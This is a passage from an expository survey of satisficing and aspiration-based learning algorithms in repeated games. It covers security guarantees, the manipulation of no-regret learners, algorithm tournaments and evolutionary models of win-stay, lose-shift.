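5. If the new aspiration is at or just below its maximin value, it plays its maximin action in every round until the next reset.

The agent resets more often when, based on its records, a different aspiration seems likely to yield a higher payoff than the current one. Resets become rarer with experience but never stop.

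Crandall and Goodrich proved that SALT is secure in every repeated game with a finite number of players and actions, whatever the other players do. The proof uses the agent's estimates of what each option earns. Whenever the agent falls back on its maximin action, it earns at least its maximin value, so its estimate for that option is at least as high. If an opponent exploits the agent after it has chosen some higher aspiration, the estimate for that aspiration eventually drops below the maximin value. The agent becomes ever more likely to choose the option with the best estimate, so it ends up playing its maximin action all the time.

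The argument assumes that the agent's estimates show when it is being exploited, that it tries its maximin action at least once, and that its probability of choosing anything but the best-looking options shrinks to zero. Crandall and Goodrich built SALT to meet the last two assumptions. The first is harder to meet because SALT estimates the value of an aspiration partly from its experience with similar ones. If it generalizes too broadly, good results at one aspiration can hide losses at another, so Crandall and Goodrich require SALT to generalize only over a narrow enough range.

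The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the maximin value used here does not allow for randomizing. In the game with action C, playing A with probability 1/14 each round and B otherwise guarantees an average of about 2.14 instead of 2. The gap is larger in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Choosing each action with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, but any single action can lose every time, so the maximin value is −1 and an agent that loses every round still counts as secure.

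Crandall and Goodrich accepted this because learning the stronger kind of security seemed to interfere with learning to cooperate. They suggested that SALT could fall back on a no-regret algorithm instead of its maximin action, but left this for future work. In their simulations, some rival algorithms did better than SALT in purely competitive games.

The theorem also covers only SALT's long-run average payoff, not the opponent's. It does not limit how much SALT can lose while learning or how long learning takes. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, the pumped satisficer averages slightly more than 2, so the theorem does not rule out that outcome for SALT.

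### Manipulating a no-regret learner

No-regret learners meet a higher standard of security, because in the long run they average at least as much as a player can guarantee by randomizing. But an opponent who understands how they learn can manipulate them too.

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what a player can earn by announcing its strategy, possibly a randomized one, in advance and letting the other player choose its best reply. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a forward-looking optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. In some games, the optimizer can earn much more. The example below slightly simplifies theirs and lists the optimizer's payoff first.

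| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimizer plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, whose total climbs to 5, while Middle's total sinks to −500. Then the optimizer switches to Bottom. After about five rounds, Left's total falls below 0, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is 0. Middle is now the best reply, but its total climbs back to 0 only at the very end. The optimizer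 earns 2 in almost every round after the switch and averages about 1 over the whole game.

The learner has almost no regret, because playing any single action for all 1,000 rounds would have earned it no more than about 0. But replacing every play of Right with Middle would have earned it nearly 500. Game theorists call this missed gain swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that the same trick works against all "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff is far below the best action's. Several popular no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total payoff.

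An optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret.

These theorems don't cover aspiration rules, which are not no-regret because a satisfied satisficer can keep missing a better action forever. They also don't strictly cover the prisoner's dilemma, because they assume that the learner has no action that its alternatives always match or beat, and cooperation is such an action. But as explained earlier, a no-regret learner ends up defecting there almost all the time, so the optimizer can't do better than defect. The table compares the long-run average payoffs when a patient, fully informed optimizer meets each type of agent, with the agent's own payoff listed first.

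| Agent facing the optimizer | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, fixed aspiration of 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 4.5 |
| Satisficer, moving aspiration with λ = 0.99 | 4, 4 | 2.0, 4.3 |
| No-regret learner | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In this game, a satisficer whose aspiration changes slowly earns at least as much as the no-regret learner. The benefit of the no-regret learner's caution is that its opponent's payoff stays low too.

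### Every satisficer has a game it can lose

Deng and colleagues showed that no swap regret is enough to protect a learner. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that it is also necessary. If a learning rule can incur lasting swap regret, then in some game an optimizer earns more than the Stackelberg value against it, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

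The proof constructs a game from a sequence of payoffs on which the learner's rule performs badly. In each round, the optimizer receives half of what the learner forgoes by not making the best swap. A learner that always played its best reply would forgo nothing, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0. Against a learner using this rule, the optimizer receives half of the swap regret.

This theorem applies to aspiration rules, at least to those that always switch to a specific action when a payoff falls below the aspiration level. It covers any rule that determines its next move from past payoffs without chance, even if the rule ignores most of the available information, as a satisficer does. A satisficer can easily have lasting swap regret. For example, if it has settled on an action that pays 4 and another action then improves from 3.9 to 5, it never finds out and keeps playing the first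 action.

A real-life version might be a bank whose customers leave their savings in an old account while a new account pays more interest. The bank keeps the difference. A satisficer that searches at random falls outside the formal model of Mansour and colleagues, but it would lose money to this bank in the same way, because a satisfied agent doesn't search.

Satisficing may still be a good choice overall, even though such a game exists. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) studied which learning rules a player should choose if it doesn't know what its opponent wants. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible optimizer and clearly better against some. They proved that no other rule dominates a rule without swap regret, but that in some games other rules dominate multiplicative weights and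 its relatives. There are infinitely many undominated rules, so none of them is the single best.

They think of a learning rule as a menu. By committing to a rule, the learner offers its opponent a set of possible long-run outcomes, and the opponent picks the one it likes most. This is a useful way to look at win-stay, lose-shift with a fixed aspiration of 3. In the original prisoner's dilemma, its menu has three basic items, and the opponent can also mix them:

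- mutual cooperation, which pays both players 4
- constant defection by the opponent, which pays the opponent 3.5 and the satisficer 1
- constant cooperation by the opponent while the satisficer defects, which pays the opponent 0 and the satisficer 5

A learner without swap regret always ends up defecting, so its menu contains only mutual defection and the last of these items. Neither rule dominates the other. An opponent with the original payoffs picks mutual cooperation from the satisficer's menu, which gives the satisficer 4, but mutual defection from the learner's menu, which gives the learner 2. If the opponent's temptation payoff is 7, it prefers to exploit the satisficer, which then gets 1, while the learner would get 2.

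The main characterization by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues covers only no-regret rules, so it doesn't settle whether some other rule dominates a given aspiration rule. They also found undominated rules with high regret, and they pointed to earlier work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses a rule that its opponent can manipulate. Similarly, a satisficer that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma forgoes 1 point per round by not defecting, and both players are better off for it.

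### How hard the best exploit is to find

In large games, working out the best plan can be practically impossible, but the results so far assume that the optimizer knows what to do. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and knows that its opponent uses multiplicative weights. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal plan in every such game unless P = NP, which would mean that many notoriously hard problems have fast solutions. The shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. Their proof translates a version of the traveling salesman problem into a game, so a good plan for the game would give a good route.

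*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to every mean-based learner that updates its strategy without using chance and meets a condition on how quickly it abandons bad actions. The problem remains hard even if the optimizer can randomize in each round.

This gives some learning optimizers protection that satisficers lack. Multiplicative weights keeps a separate total for every action, and an optimizing opponent has to steer all of them at once. An aspiration rule keeps only its last action and one number, so it needs little computation but is also easy to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed aspiration, the opponent has only two situations to consider, as in the calculation at the start of this section. With a moving aspiration, the opponent could divide the range of possible aspirations into small steps and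 calculate the best move for each. Assos and colleagues mention that researchers have found efficient ways to play against learners with a small, bounded memory.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, a no-regret learner's opponent has little to gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that the optimizer gets close to the best possible result just by playing its best reply to the learner's current strategy in each round. Any extra gain for the optimizer is a loss for the learner, and the learner's regret limits how large that loss can be.

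An optimizer can still make a small gain when the learner's information is unreliable. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who learns from a penalty taker's record, which may contain errors. The penalty taker knows how the goalkeeper learns. Under suitable conditions, the penalty taker's total advantage grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of kicks. At that rate, a hundred times as many kicks bring ten times the advantage, so the gain per kick shrinks toward zero. The S-algorithm's loss per round need not shrink. In the zero-sum game with action C, pumping can make it lose 0.2 in every round forever.

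### Several learners against one optimizer

With more than one learner, even having no swap regret isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from the way sellers' pricing algorithms learn. They call a group of algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner can do no better than play the same strategy, possibly randomized, in every round.

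The counterexample has two learners and an optimizer, who each choose 0 or 1. Each learner scores by matching the optimizer, and the optimizer scores when the learners differ from each other. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets far ahead, so each learner chooses more or less at random and they differ about half the time. If the optimizer tosses a coin instead, one number will usually be ahead by chance. Both learners then lean toward it, so they agree more often. The optimizer therefore does better with planned alternation than with random play, even though each learner uses an algorithm with no swap regret.

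Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect a group of learners if all of them follow the scheme. But the learners have to calculate a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. The researchers also proved that no fast method can provide this protection in every game while ensuring that each learner has no regret, unless there is a fast randomized way to find Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists doubt that there is.

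The learners in that scheme must know their own payoffs for every combination of moves and see the optimizer's moves. Satisficers that see only their own payoffs couldn't use the scheme, and their aspiration rules don't reliably protect even one satisficer against a single optimizer.

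## Computer tournaments between satisficing and optimizing algorithms

The theorems don't show how satisficers do against optimizers that don't know the satisficer's rule and have to learn as they play. Researchers have tested this in computer tournaments, where algorithms play many different games against each other and against copies of themselves. Satisficers usually do very well with each other. Their results against optimizers are mixed, and are worse when the optimizers can remember the previous round.

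In their 2008 report, Crandall and Goodrich compared two satisficers, the S-algorithm and SALT, with three optimizers, Q-learning, the related WoLF-PHC, and Exp3. Like the satisficers, these optimizers learn only from their own payoffs. Exp3 is a no-regret learner that plays an action more often the higher its past payoffs, but keeps trying the others.

Most matches lasted 200,000 rounds. The scores are averages over the last 10,000, so they leave out whatever an algorithm lost while it was learning.

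### Playing against copies of themselves

The table shows average payoffs in self-play in four games whose highest payoff is 100.

| Game | S-algorithm | Optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 100 | 50 |
| Chicken | 86 | about 75 |
| Battle of the sexes | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Shapley's game | about 33 | 50 (Q-learning and Exp3) |

In this stag hunt, the players get 100 each if they hunt together and 50 each if they both hunt alone. If only one turns up for the joint hunt, that player loses 125 and the other gets 75. While both players choose at random, joining the hunt yields −12.5 on average and hunting alone yields 62.5, so the optimizers learn to hunt alone. A satisficer with an aspiration close to 100 keeps searching until both players happen to join the hunt.

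In chicken, each player can yield or insist. Both get 86 if both yield and 29 if both insist. If only one insists, it gets 100 and the other gets 57. The optimizers usually ended up with one player insisting and the other yielding, while the satisficers both yielded.

Satisficers can't learn to take turns at winning in Shapley's game. Each player has three actions, and in every round either one player gets 100 and the other nothing, or both get nothing. The players could average 50 each by taking turns, but a satisficer that has just lost starts searching again, and the players' moves end up looking random.

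The satisficers in this comparison started with an aspiration equal to the highest payoff in the game. Satisficers that started with a random aspiration instead did clearly worse in randomly generated games. Satisficers also learned much faster than the optimizers. They settled within about 100 rounds in all 50 random games, while the optimizers still hadn't settled after 15,000.

### Cooperation in larger groups

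To study larger groups, Stimpson and Goodrich designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma for any number of players. Each player has M units of a resource and decides how many to contribute to a group project and how many to keep. If N players contribute u₁ to u_N units, player i's payoff is

R_i = (average contribution − k·u_i) / (M(1 − k)),

where k lies between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything, and 0 if nobody contributes. With three players, one unit each and k = 0.6, a player who keeps its unit always gains 0.67 and costs each of the others 0.83.

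Stimpson and Goodrich first tried players that form beliefs about what the others will do and favor actions with high expected payoffs. These players never learned to cooperate, because the gain from keeping a unit is the same whatever the others do, so their beliefs did not affect their choices. In groups of five with three units each, their payoffs averaged 0.5 when they chose at random, but only about 0.01 when they nearly always picked the action that looked best.

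Q-learners did somewhat better. With one unit each, they cooperated about 40 percent of the time in pairs, 35 percent in groups of three and 20 percent in groups of ten.

Two satisficers usually reached full or nearly full cooperation, even with 20 units each. Larger groups did worse, and with ten players and several units each, the average payoff fell toward 0.5, the payoff from contributing at random.

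Small differences between satisficers can also hurt them. In 2008, Crandall and Goodrich let each player spend a different number of rounds estimating the highest available payoff before setting its aspiration. The players then began lowering their aspirations at different times, and their payoffs averaged only about 0.85 in groups of three with three possible contributions. SALT, which learns when to reset its aspiration, averaged close to 1. But its payoffs dropped sharply in larger groups unless Crandall and Goodrich changed a setting to make it explore different aspirations for longer.

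### Head-to-head matches

SALT outscored every rival it played in 50 random two-player games with five actions per player. It also earned more against Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and the S-algorithm than each of them earned against a copy of itself. It earned slightly less against Exp3 than Exp3 earned against itself.

SALT's advantage disappeared in zero-sum games, where players gain nothing by cooperating. In 50 random zero-sum games with payoffs between −8 and 8, both SALT and the S-algorithm beat Q-learning but lost by small margins to Exp3 and WoLF-PHC. Exp3 and WoLF-PHC can learn to randomize, which is often the best defense in such games, while satisficers look for a single action. SALT, which has a long-run security guarantee that the S-algorithm lacks, did a little better than the S-algorithm. Crandall and Goodrich recommend other algorithms when a game is known to be purely competitive.

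### Which algorithms take over a population

Crandall and Goodrich also simulated a large population in which each of the five algorithms started with a 20 percent share. In every generation, agents met in random pairs and played one of the 50 random games for 200,000 rounds. Algorithms with above-average scores became more common. SALT soon made up almost the whole population.

None of the other four algorithms could invade a population of SALT agents. SALT agents in any number could invade populations of Q-learning, WoLF-PHC or the S-algorithm, but they could invade a population of Exp3 only if at least 10.16 percent of their matches were with other SALT agents.

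In a population where nearly everyone uses Exp3, a SALT agent earns more than an Exp3 agent in matches with other SALT agents and slightly less in matches with Exp3. These differences cancel out at the threshold, where 10.16 percent of its matches are with other SALT agents, so the loss in a match with Exp3 must be about a ninth of the gain in a match with SALT. A few SALT agents scattered through a large Exp3 population would rarely meet each other and would die out. Exp3 is therefore evolutionarily stable against SALT, just as SALT is against Exp3. SALT's 20 percent starting share helped it win.

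The outcome also depends on the game. The table shows the population after 1,000 generations when everyone plays the same game.

| Game | Final population |
|---|---|
| Chicken | SALT 100% |
| Stag hunt | SALT 90%, S-algorithm 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S-algorithm 84%, SALT 16% |
| Shapley's game | S-algorithm 98%, SALT 2% |
| Battle of the sexes | Q-learning 100% |

SALT's occasional resets slightly lowered its payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so the simpler S-algorithm ended up with the larger share. When Crandall and Goodrich left out the S-algorithm, SALT took over completely in that game.

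Q-learning won the battle of the sexes. Every algorithm averages 87.5 against its own kind in that game, so Q-learning must have done better in mixed matches, presumably because it got its preferred outcome more often. A satisficer whose aspiration has dropped to 75 will accept the worse of the two good outcomes rather than hold out for 100.

An algorithm can take over a population without earning much. The S-algorithm did so in Shapley's game, although its copies earn only about 33 there, compared with 50 for copies of Q-learning or Exp3.

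A different opponent might have changed the result in random games too. Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2018), in *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, tested the S-algorithm against UCB, which picks the action with the highest total of average payoff plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. The table shows the average payoff to each row's algorithm over 1,000 random games, with payoffs between −9 and 9.

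| | Against UCB | Against S-algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **UCB** | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| **S-algorithm** | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The choice between the S-algorithm and UCB is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more with UCB whichever of the two the opponent uses, yet two players using the S-algorithm earn more than two using UCB. In a population with only these two types and random matching, UCB would take over from any starting share. SALT might do better than the S-algorithm, but the tournament didn't include it.

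### Rivals that remember the last round

The Q-learning agents in the 2008 tournament had no memory of previous moves. They couldn't learn, for example, that defection tends to yield a lower payoff in the round after another defection.

In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy and Métivier (2010) tested the S-algorithm against rivals, some of which had such a memory. The researchers, who had no part in designing the S-algorithm, ranked it alongside 11 other algorithms in randomly generated games. They repeatedly removed the worst algorithm and recalculated the scores without it, so an algorithm couldn't win just by exploiting weak opponents.

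| Setting | Rank of S-algorithm | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| General games | 2nd of 12 | M-Qubed |
| Both players always get the same payoff | 6th of 12 | Exp3 |
| Zero-sum games | 6th of 12 | Exp3 |
| General games, more rivals with memory | 7th of 12 | Q-learning with memory |

M-Qubed, another algorithm by Crandall and Goodrich, combines ideas from satisficing and optimizing. It learns the long-run value of each action, as Q-learning does, but starts with high estimates and falls back on a safe strategy if they prove too optimistic. In games with identical payoffs, sixth place was close to first, since the top nine algorithms all averaged between 7.27 and 7.39.

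The last row of the table is more troubling for satisficers. Ordinary Q-learning had come ninth in general games, but a version that remembers both players' last moves and gradually forgets old payoffs came first. In a separate tournament where rivals had only the forgetting feature, the S-algorithm came third and Q-learning fifth, so forgetting alone didn't have this effect.

To use this kind of memory, an optimizer has to see its opponent's moves. In *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (2011), Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich avoided this requirement with R-lopars, a form of Q-learning that remembers its own last action and payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to work out what the other player did. R-lopars also starts with high payoff estimates and counts future payoffs, discounted by 5 percent per round.

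They entered R-lopars in a tournament with ten other algorithms, including two versions of the S-algorithm. One compares its latest payoff with its aspiration, while the other uses its average payoff instead and updates its aspiration more slowly. Each match lasted 300,000 rounds. The table shows results for seven of the algorithms, averaged over 12 well-known games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column gives each algorithm's average share of the population after 1,000 generations.

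| Algorithm | Average payoff | Population share |
|---|---|---|
| R-lopars | 0.633 | 31.0% |
| S-algorithm, average payoff | 0.598 | 17.4% |
| Q-learning with high starting estimates | 0.597 | 0.0% |
| S-algorithm, latest payoff | 0.563 | 11.1% |
| GIGA-WoLF (a no-regret learner) | 0.552 | 14.0% |
| Exp3 | 0.540 | 0.2% |
| WoLF-PHC | 0.531 | 4.1% |

Q-learning with high starting estimates earned almost exactly as much as the better satisficer but died out in the population runs. It did well against other types but much worse than R-lopars in self-play, so its payoffs fell as it became more common.

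The satisficers took over completely in the stag hunt, in chicken and in a game where both players prefer the same outcome. They almost disappeared in the battle of the sexes and a similar coordination game, where GIGA-WoLF and a version of Q-learning without memory won. This matches the 2008 result that satisficers are good at finding outcomes that suit both players but poor at bargaining with optimizers over who gets the better deal.

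In the prisoner's dilemma, R-lopars and the two satisficers had nearly the same average payoffs, between 0.358 and 0.361, but R-lopars took over the whole population. The game's payoffs (T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0) may have helped it. Because 2R equals T + P, any optimizer that discounts the future does better by defecting against win-stay, lose-shift than by cooperating with it. We don't know whether R-lopars learned to do this.

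R-lopars also had the highest average payoff in each of three sets of 200 random games. The two satisficers ranked fourth and eighth when the players had common interests, and sixth and eighth when their interests partly conflicted. In purely competitive games, one ranked ninth and the other last. SALT was not in this tournament either.

These results suggest that the S-algorithm succeeds partly because it starts with a high aspiration, which an optimizer can copy. In the 12 well-known games, Q-learning with memory of its last action averaged 0.597 with high starting estimates and 0.583 with random ones. Crandall and colleagues concluded that an algorithm's initial expectations and memory can matter as much as its goal.

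### Using an aspiration level to choose a strategy

A satisficer can also apply its rule to whole strategies instead of single actions. The strategies it chooses from, known as experts, can themselves be optimizers.

Satisficing seems to work better for choosing between experts. Bouzy and colleagues tried several algorithms for this and found that only the S-algorithm did it well. When it chose between UCB and M-Qubed, the combination came first in a tournament, with an average score of 4.88. Alone, M-Qubed scored 4.74, UCB 4.60 and the S-algorithm 4.17.

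Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, developed this idea further. He first proposed measuring how well an algorithm chooses between experts by its disappointment, which is the payoff it would have earned by always following its best expert, minus what it did earn. Unlike regret, disappointment takes into account how the opponent would have reacted.

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the 2011 tournament. Its opponent uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The agent has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

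| Agent's play | Average payoff | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

Cooperating has high regret because defecting against the opponent's 20 cooperative moves would have earned 1 per round. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, so cooperating was the better choice and causes no disappointment.

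No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate forever only if the agent's first 100 moves match a secret sequence, which the agent has practically no chance of guessing. Crandall therefore looked for an algorithm that does well against the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet.

His algorithm S++ starts with a set of experts that it calculates from both players' payoffs. Some of them lead: they aim for a particular outcome, such as mutual cooperation, and punish an opponent who profits by deviating from it. Others follow, by going along with an outcome the opponent seems to want, playing safe, or learning the opponent's habits and planning the best response. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four leaders and eight followers. S++ then works as follows:

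1. It calculates each expert's potential, which is roughly the payoff the expert will earn if the opponent responds as hoped.
2. It sets its aspiration to the highest potential.
3. It considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration.
4. It picks one of these and keeps it if the payoffs meet the aspiration. If they fall short, it may switch to another at random.
5. It moves its aspiration toward the payoffs it receives, with λ = 0.99, and returns to step 3.

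For example, one leader in the prisoner's dilemma aims for mutual cooperation and has a potential of 0.6. Another aims for the players to take turns exploiting each other and has a potential of 0.5. If S++ has an aspiration of 0.6 but keeps getting 0.2, turn-taking will become an option after 29 rounds.

Two further rules can override this procedure. If the agent's total payoff falls too far below what its maximin value would have given it, S++ plays its maximin strategy from then on. If the expert that learns the opponent's habits is eligible and has the best record so far, S++ uses it. S++ is therefore partly an optimizer. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, it also needs both players' payoffs as input.

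Crandall tested S++ against 12 opponents in ten games. S++ uses an aspiration level to rule out unpromising experts, and the S-algorithm then chooses from those that remain. After 1,000 rounds, its average disappointment was below 0.05, much less than when the S-algorithm chose from all the experts. The same filter also helped Exp3, UCB and a third selection method, so much of the improvement comes from the filter, whichever selection method is used with it.

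In a second tournament, S++ and seven strong rivals played 50 random games of 50,000 rounds each. Godfather, a strategy that offers a fair compromise and punishes opponents who refuse it, had the highest average over the first 100 rounds, but its lead over S++ was not statistically significant. After 1,000 rounds, S++ was ahead of every rival except one that used the same aspiration filter. By the end, M-Qubed, which learns more slowly, had caught up with S++. S++ also handled errors in its information about the other player's payoffs much better than Godfather did.

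### Games, length of play and tuning

Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) complained in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* that most claims about how such algorithms perform rest on small experiments. The tournaments described here are fairly large, but their results still depend on how the researchers set them up.

The choice of games can favor one side. *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games* (Airiau, Saha and Sen, 2007) used the 57 distinct conflict games in which two players have two actions each and neither ranks any two outcomes equally. The winner was fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to how often the opponent has played each action so far. No satisficer took part, and the games would have put one at a disadvantage. They exclude every game where both players have the same favorite outcome,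 such as the stag hunt. Only four of the 57 have a single pure-strategy equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the satisficers' ability to escape bad equilibria would rarely have helped.

Rankings also depend on the number of rounds. Fictitious play was among the top three in Bouzy and Métivier's tournament when matches lasted 100 rounds, but fell behind in longer ones. The S-algorithm climbed to third place by about 30,000 rounds and stayed there. Crandall pointed out that many real interactions last no more than tens or hundreds of rounds. Scores from the last 10,000 of 200,000 rounds are therefore weak evidence of how SALT, which learns more slowly than the S-algorithm, would do in interactions that short.

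Most of the evidence in favor of satisficers comes from researchers who developed these algorithms and also chose the rivals' settings, though they took some precautions. In the SALT experiments, Crandall and Goodrich drew the satisficers' settings at random from a range of reasonable values. Crandall and colleagues used published settings for the rivals where they could, and they reran their tournament with fast and slow versions of every algorithm and found no overall advantage for either. Bouzy and Métivier tuned the players by entering several versions of the same algorithm. The S-algorithm finished second, which is the best independent evidence in its favor.

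None of the rivals was a fully informed, forward-looking optimizer like the one in the previous section. R-lopars and Q-learning with memory take future payoffs into account, and so does BR1, an optimizer in Crandall's tournaments that predicts the opponent's next move from the last round. But these algorithms have to learn from experience how their opponent reacts, and they don't track its aspiration level. They might discover by trial and error that cheating raises their payoffs, but they can't plan a pumping cycle around the satisficer's current aspiration.

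A patient opponent may be able to exploit a satisficer. When Crandall had single experts play chicken against an S-algorithm that was itself choosing between experts, several of them eventually averaged close to the maximum payoff of 1. An expert can get that much only if the satisficer yields almost every time, which leaves the satisficer with about 0.33, its maximin value. The experts had to stick to their strategy for many rounds before the satisficer gave in. BR1 also gave in, so optimizers that learn from experience can have the same weakness.

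## Evolutionary models of satisficers under selection

Nowak and Sigmund made win-stay, lose-shift famous with simulations in which varied, partly random strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma competed under mutation and selection. Win-stay, lose-shift did better than tit-for-tat, the most celebrated strategy for the game at the time. Nowak and Sigmund attributed its success to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit players who always cooperate.

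When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long game with rare mistakes, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 they average 2.75. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake and average almost 4.

Exploiting unconditional cooperators matters because their presence allows defectors to spread. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns almost 4, which is more than the tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Cooperators therefore spread, and defectors can then exploit them. A win-stay, lose-shift player that defects on a cooperator by accident gets 5 and keeps defecting until the next mistake. The cooperator is exploited half the time and averages 2, so it can't spread.

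These advantages help win-stay, lose-shift stay dominant in a population but don't help it take over. A single player using it among constant defectors averages a payoff of 1, while the defectors get 2 against each other.

Posch and colleagues asked whether selection or learning could adjust aspiration levels so that satisficers reach an efficient outcome. They analyzed games with two players and two actions and concluded that, in many kinds of interaction, a rule based only on one's own payoff isn't enough. For the prisoner's dilemma, however, later simulations showed how play could move from defection to cooperation.

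### Which aspiration levels resist newcomers

Tanabe and Masuda first compared the five types of player with fixed aspirations described earlier. The table applies their formulas to payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. It shows the average payoff of each row's type against each column's type in a very long game with rare mistakes.

| Type (aspiration) | Indifferent | Modest | Win-stay, lose-shift | Greedy | Insatiable |
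|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent (below 0)** | 2.75 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| **Modest (0 to 2)** | 3.33 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift (2 to 4)** | 2.75 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
| **Greedy (4 to 5)** | 3 | 1 | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| **Insatiable (above 5)** | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 |

A type can resist all rare newcomers if no type earns more against it than it earns against itself. Only win-stay, lose-shift and the modest type, which is content with mutual defection, pass this test. Their payoffs against themselves, 4 and 2 respectively, are the highest in their columns. In general, win-stay, lose-shift needs 2R > T + P to pass, the same condition that makes a patient optimizer cooperate with it.

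The modest type's stability depends on the condition 3P > R + 2S. A win-stay, lose-shift newcomer among modest players spends a fifth of its time in mutual cooperation, two fifths being exploited and two fifths in mutual defection. Its average payoff is therefore (R + 2S + 2P)/5, which is below P exactly when the condition holds. Here 3P is 6 and R + 2S is 4, so the newcomer fails. In the other common version of the game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal in both stability conditions.

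Greedy players can also keep out win-stay, lose-shift, even though they cooperate less. Two greedy players are disappointed by both 4 and 2, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 3. When a greedy player meets win-stay, lose-shift, the pair repeats a three-round cycle of mutual cooperation, exploitation by the greedy player and mutual defection. A forward-looking optimizer can use the same cycle to exploit a satisficer, but the greedy player produces it without planning, by switching moves whenever it is disappointed.

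When a greedy player meets a win-stay, lose-shift player, the greedy player averages 3.67 and the other averages 2. A win-stay, lose-shift newcomer in a greedy population therefore earns less than the 3 that greedy players get from each other. A modest newcomer can invade a greedy population, however, because it mostly defects and averages 3.5.

Given these numbers and random matching, win-stay, lose-shift must start as more than half of the population to outgrow modest players, and more than three quarters to outgrow greedy ones.

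### How learning gets a population out of defection

If aspirations are fixed, selection can raise them from 0 to about 2, but no further. At that point the players are modest, and a mutant with a slightly higher aspiration does worse. Tanabe and Masuda therefore let players inherit two traits, a starting aspiration and a learning speed h, which is 1 − λ in the aspiration rule. When h = 0, a player's aspiration never changes.

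Learning helps because it lets a single mistake turn mutual defection into cooperation. Suppose two players have been defecting for a while, so that both aspirations are close to 2, and one of them cooperates by mistake. The table shows how the other player's aspiration changes.

| What happens to the partner | Aspiration if h = 0.1 | Aspiration if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 5 from the mistake | 2.30 | 2.60 |
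| Gets 2 from mutual defection and is disappointed | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| Tries cooperation and gets 0 | 2.04 | 1.98 |

By then the player that made the mistake has also received a 5, which has raised its aspiration above 2. If h = 0.1, mutual defection now disappoints both players, and they switch to cooperation together. If h = 0.2, the partner is content with 2 again, and the attempt fails. In general, the attempt succeeds if (1 − h)² > (P − S)/(T − P). With these payoffs, h must be below about 0.18. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, h only has to be below 0.5.

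The simulated population had 500 players. Each played 200 rounds against every other player and made the wrong move 2 percent of the time. After each generation, the researchers picked two players at random, and one copied the other's inherited traits with small random changes. The player with the lower payoff was more likely to do the copying, and did so 73 percent of the time when the payoffs differed by 1 point per round. Players did not copy anything another player had learned during its games.

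At the start, all 500 players opened with defection, had aspirations between −1 and 0, and did not learn. The population then went through three stages:

1. **Learning speeds up.** The average h passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations. Learners could reach cooperation with each other, while nonlearners could not.
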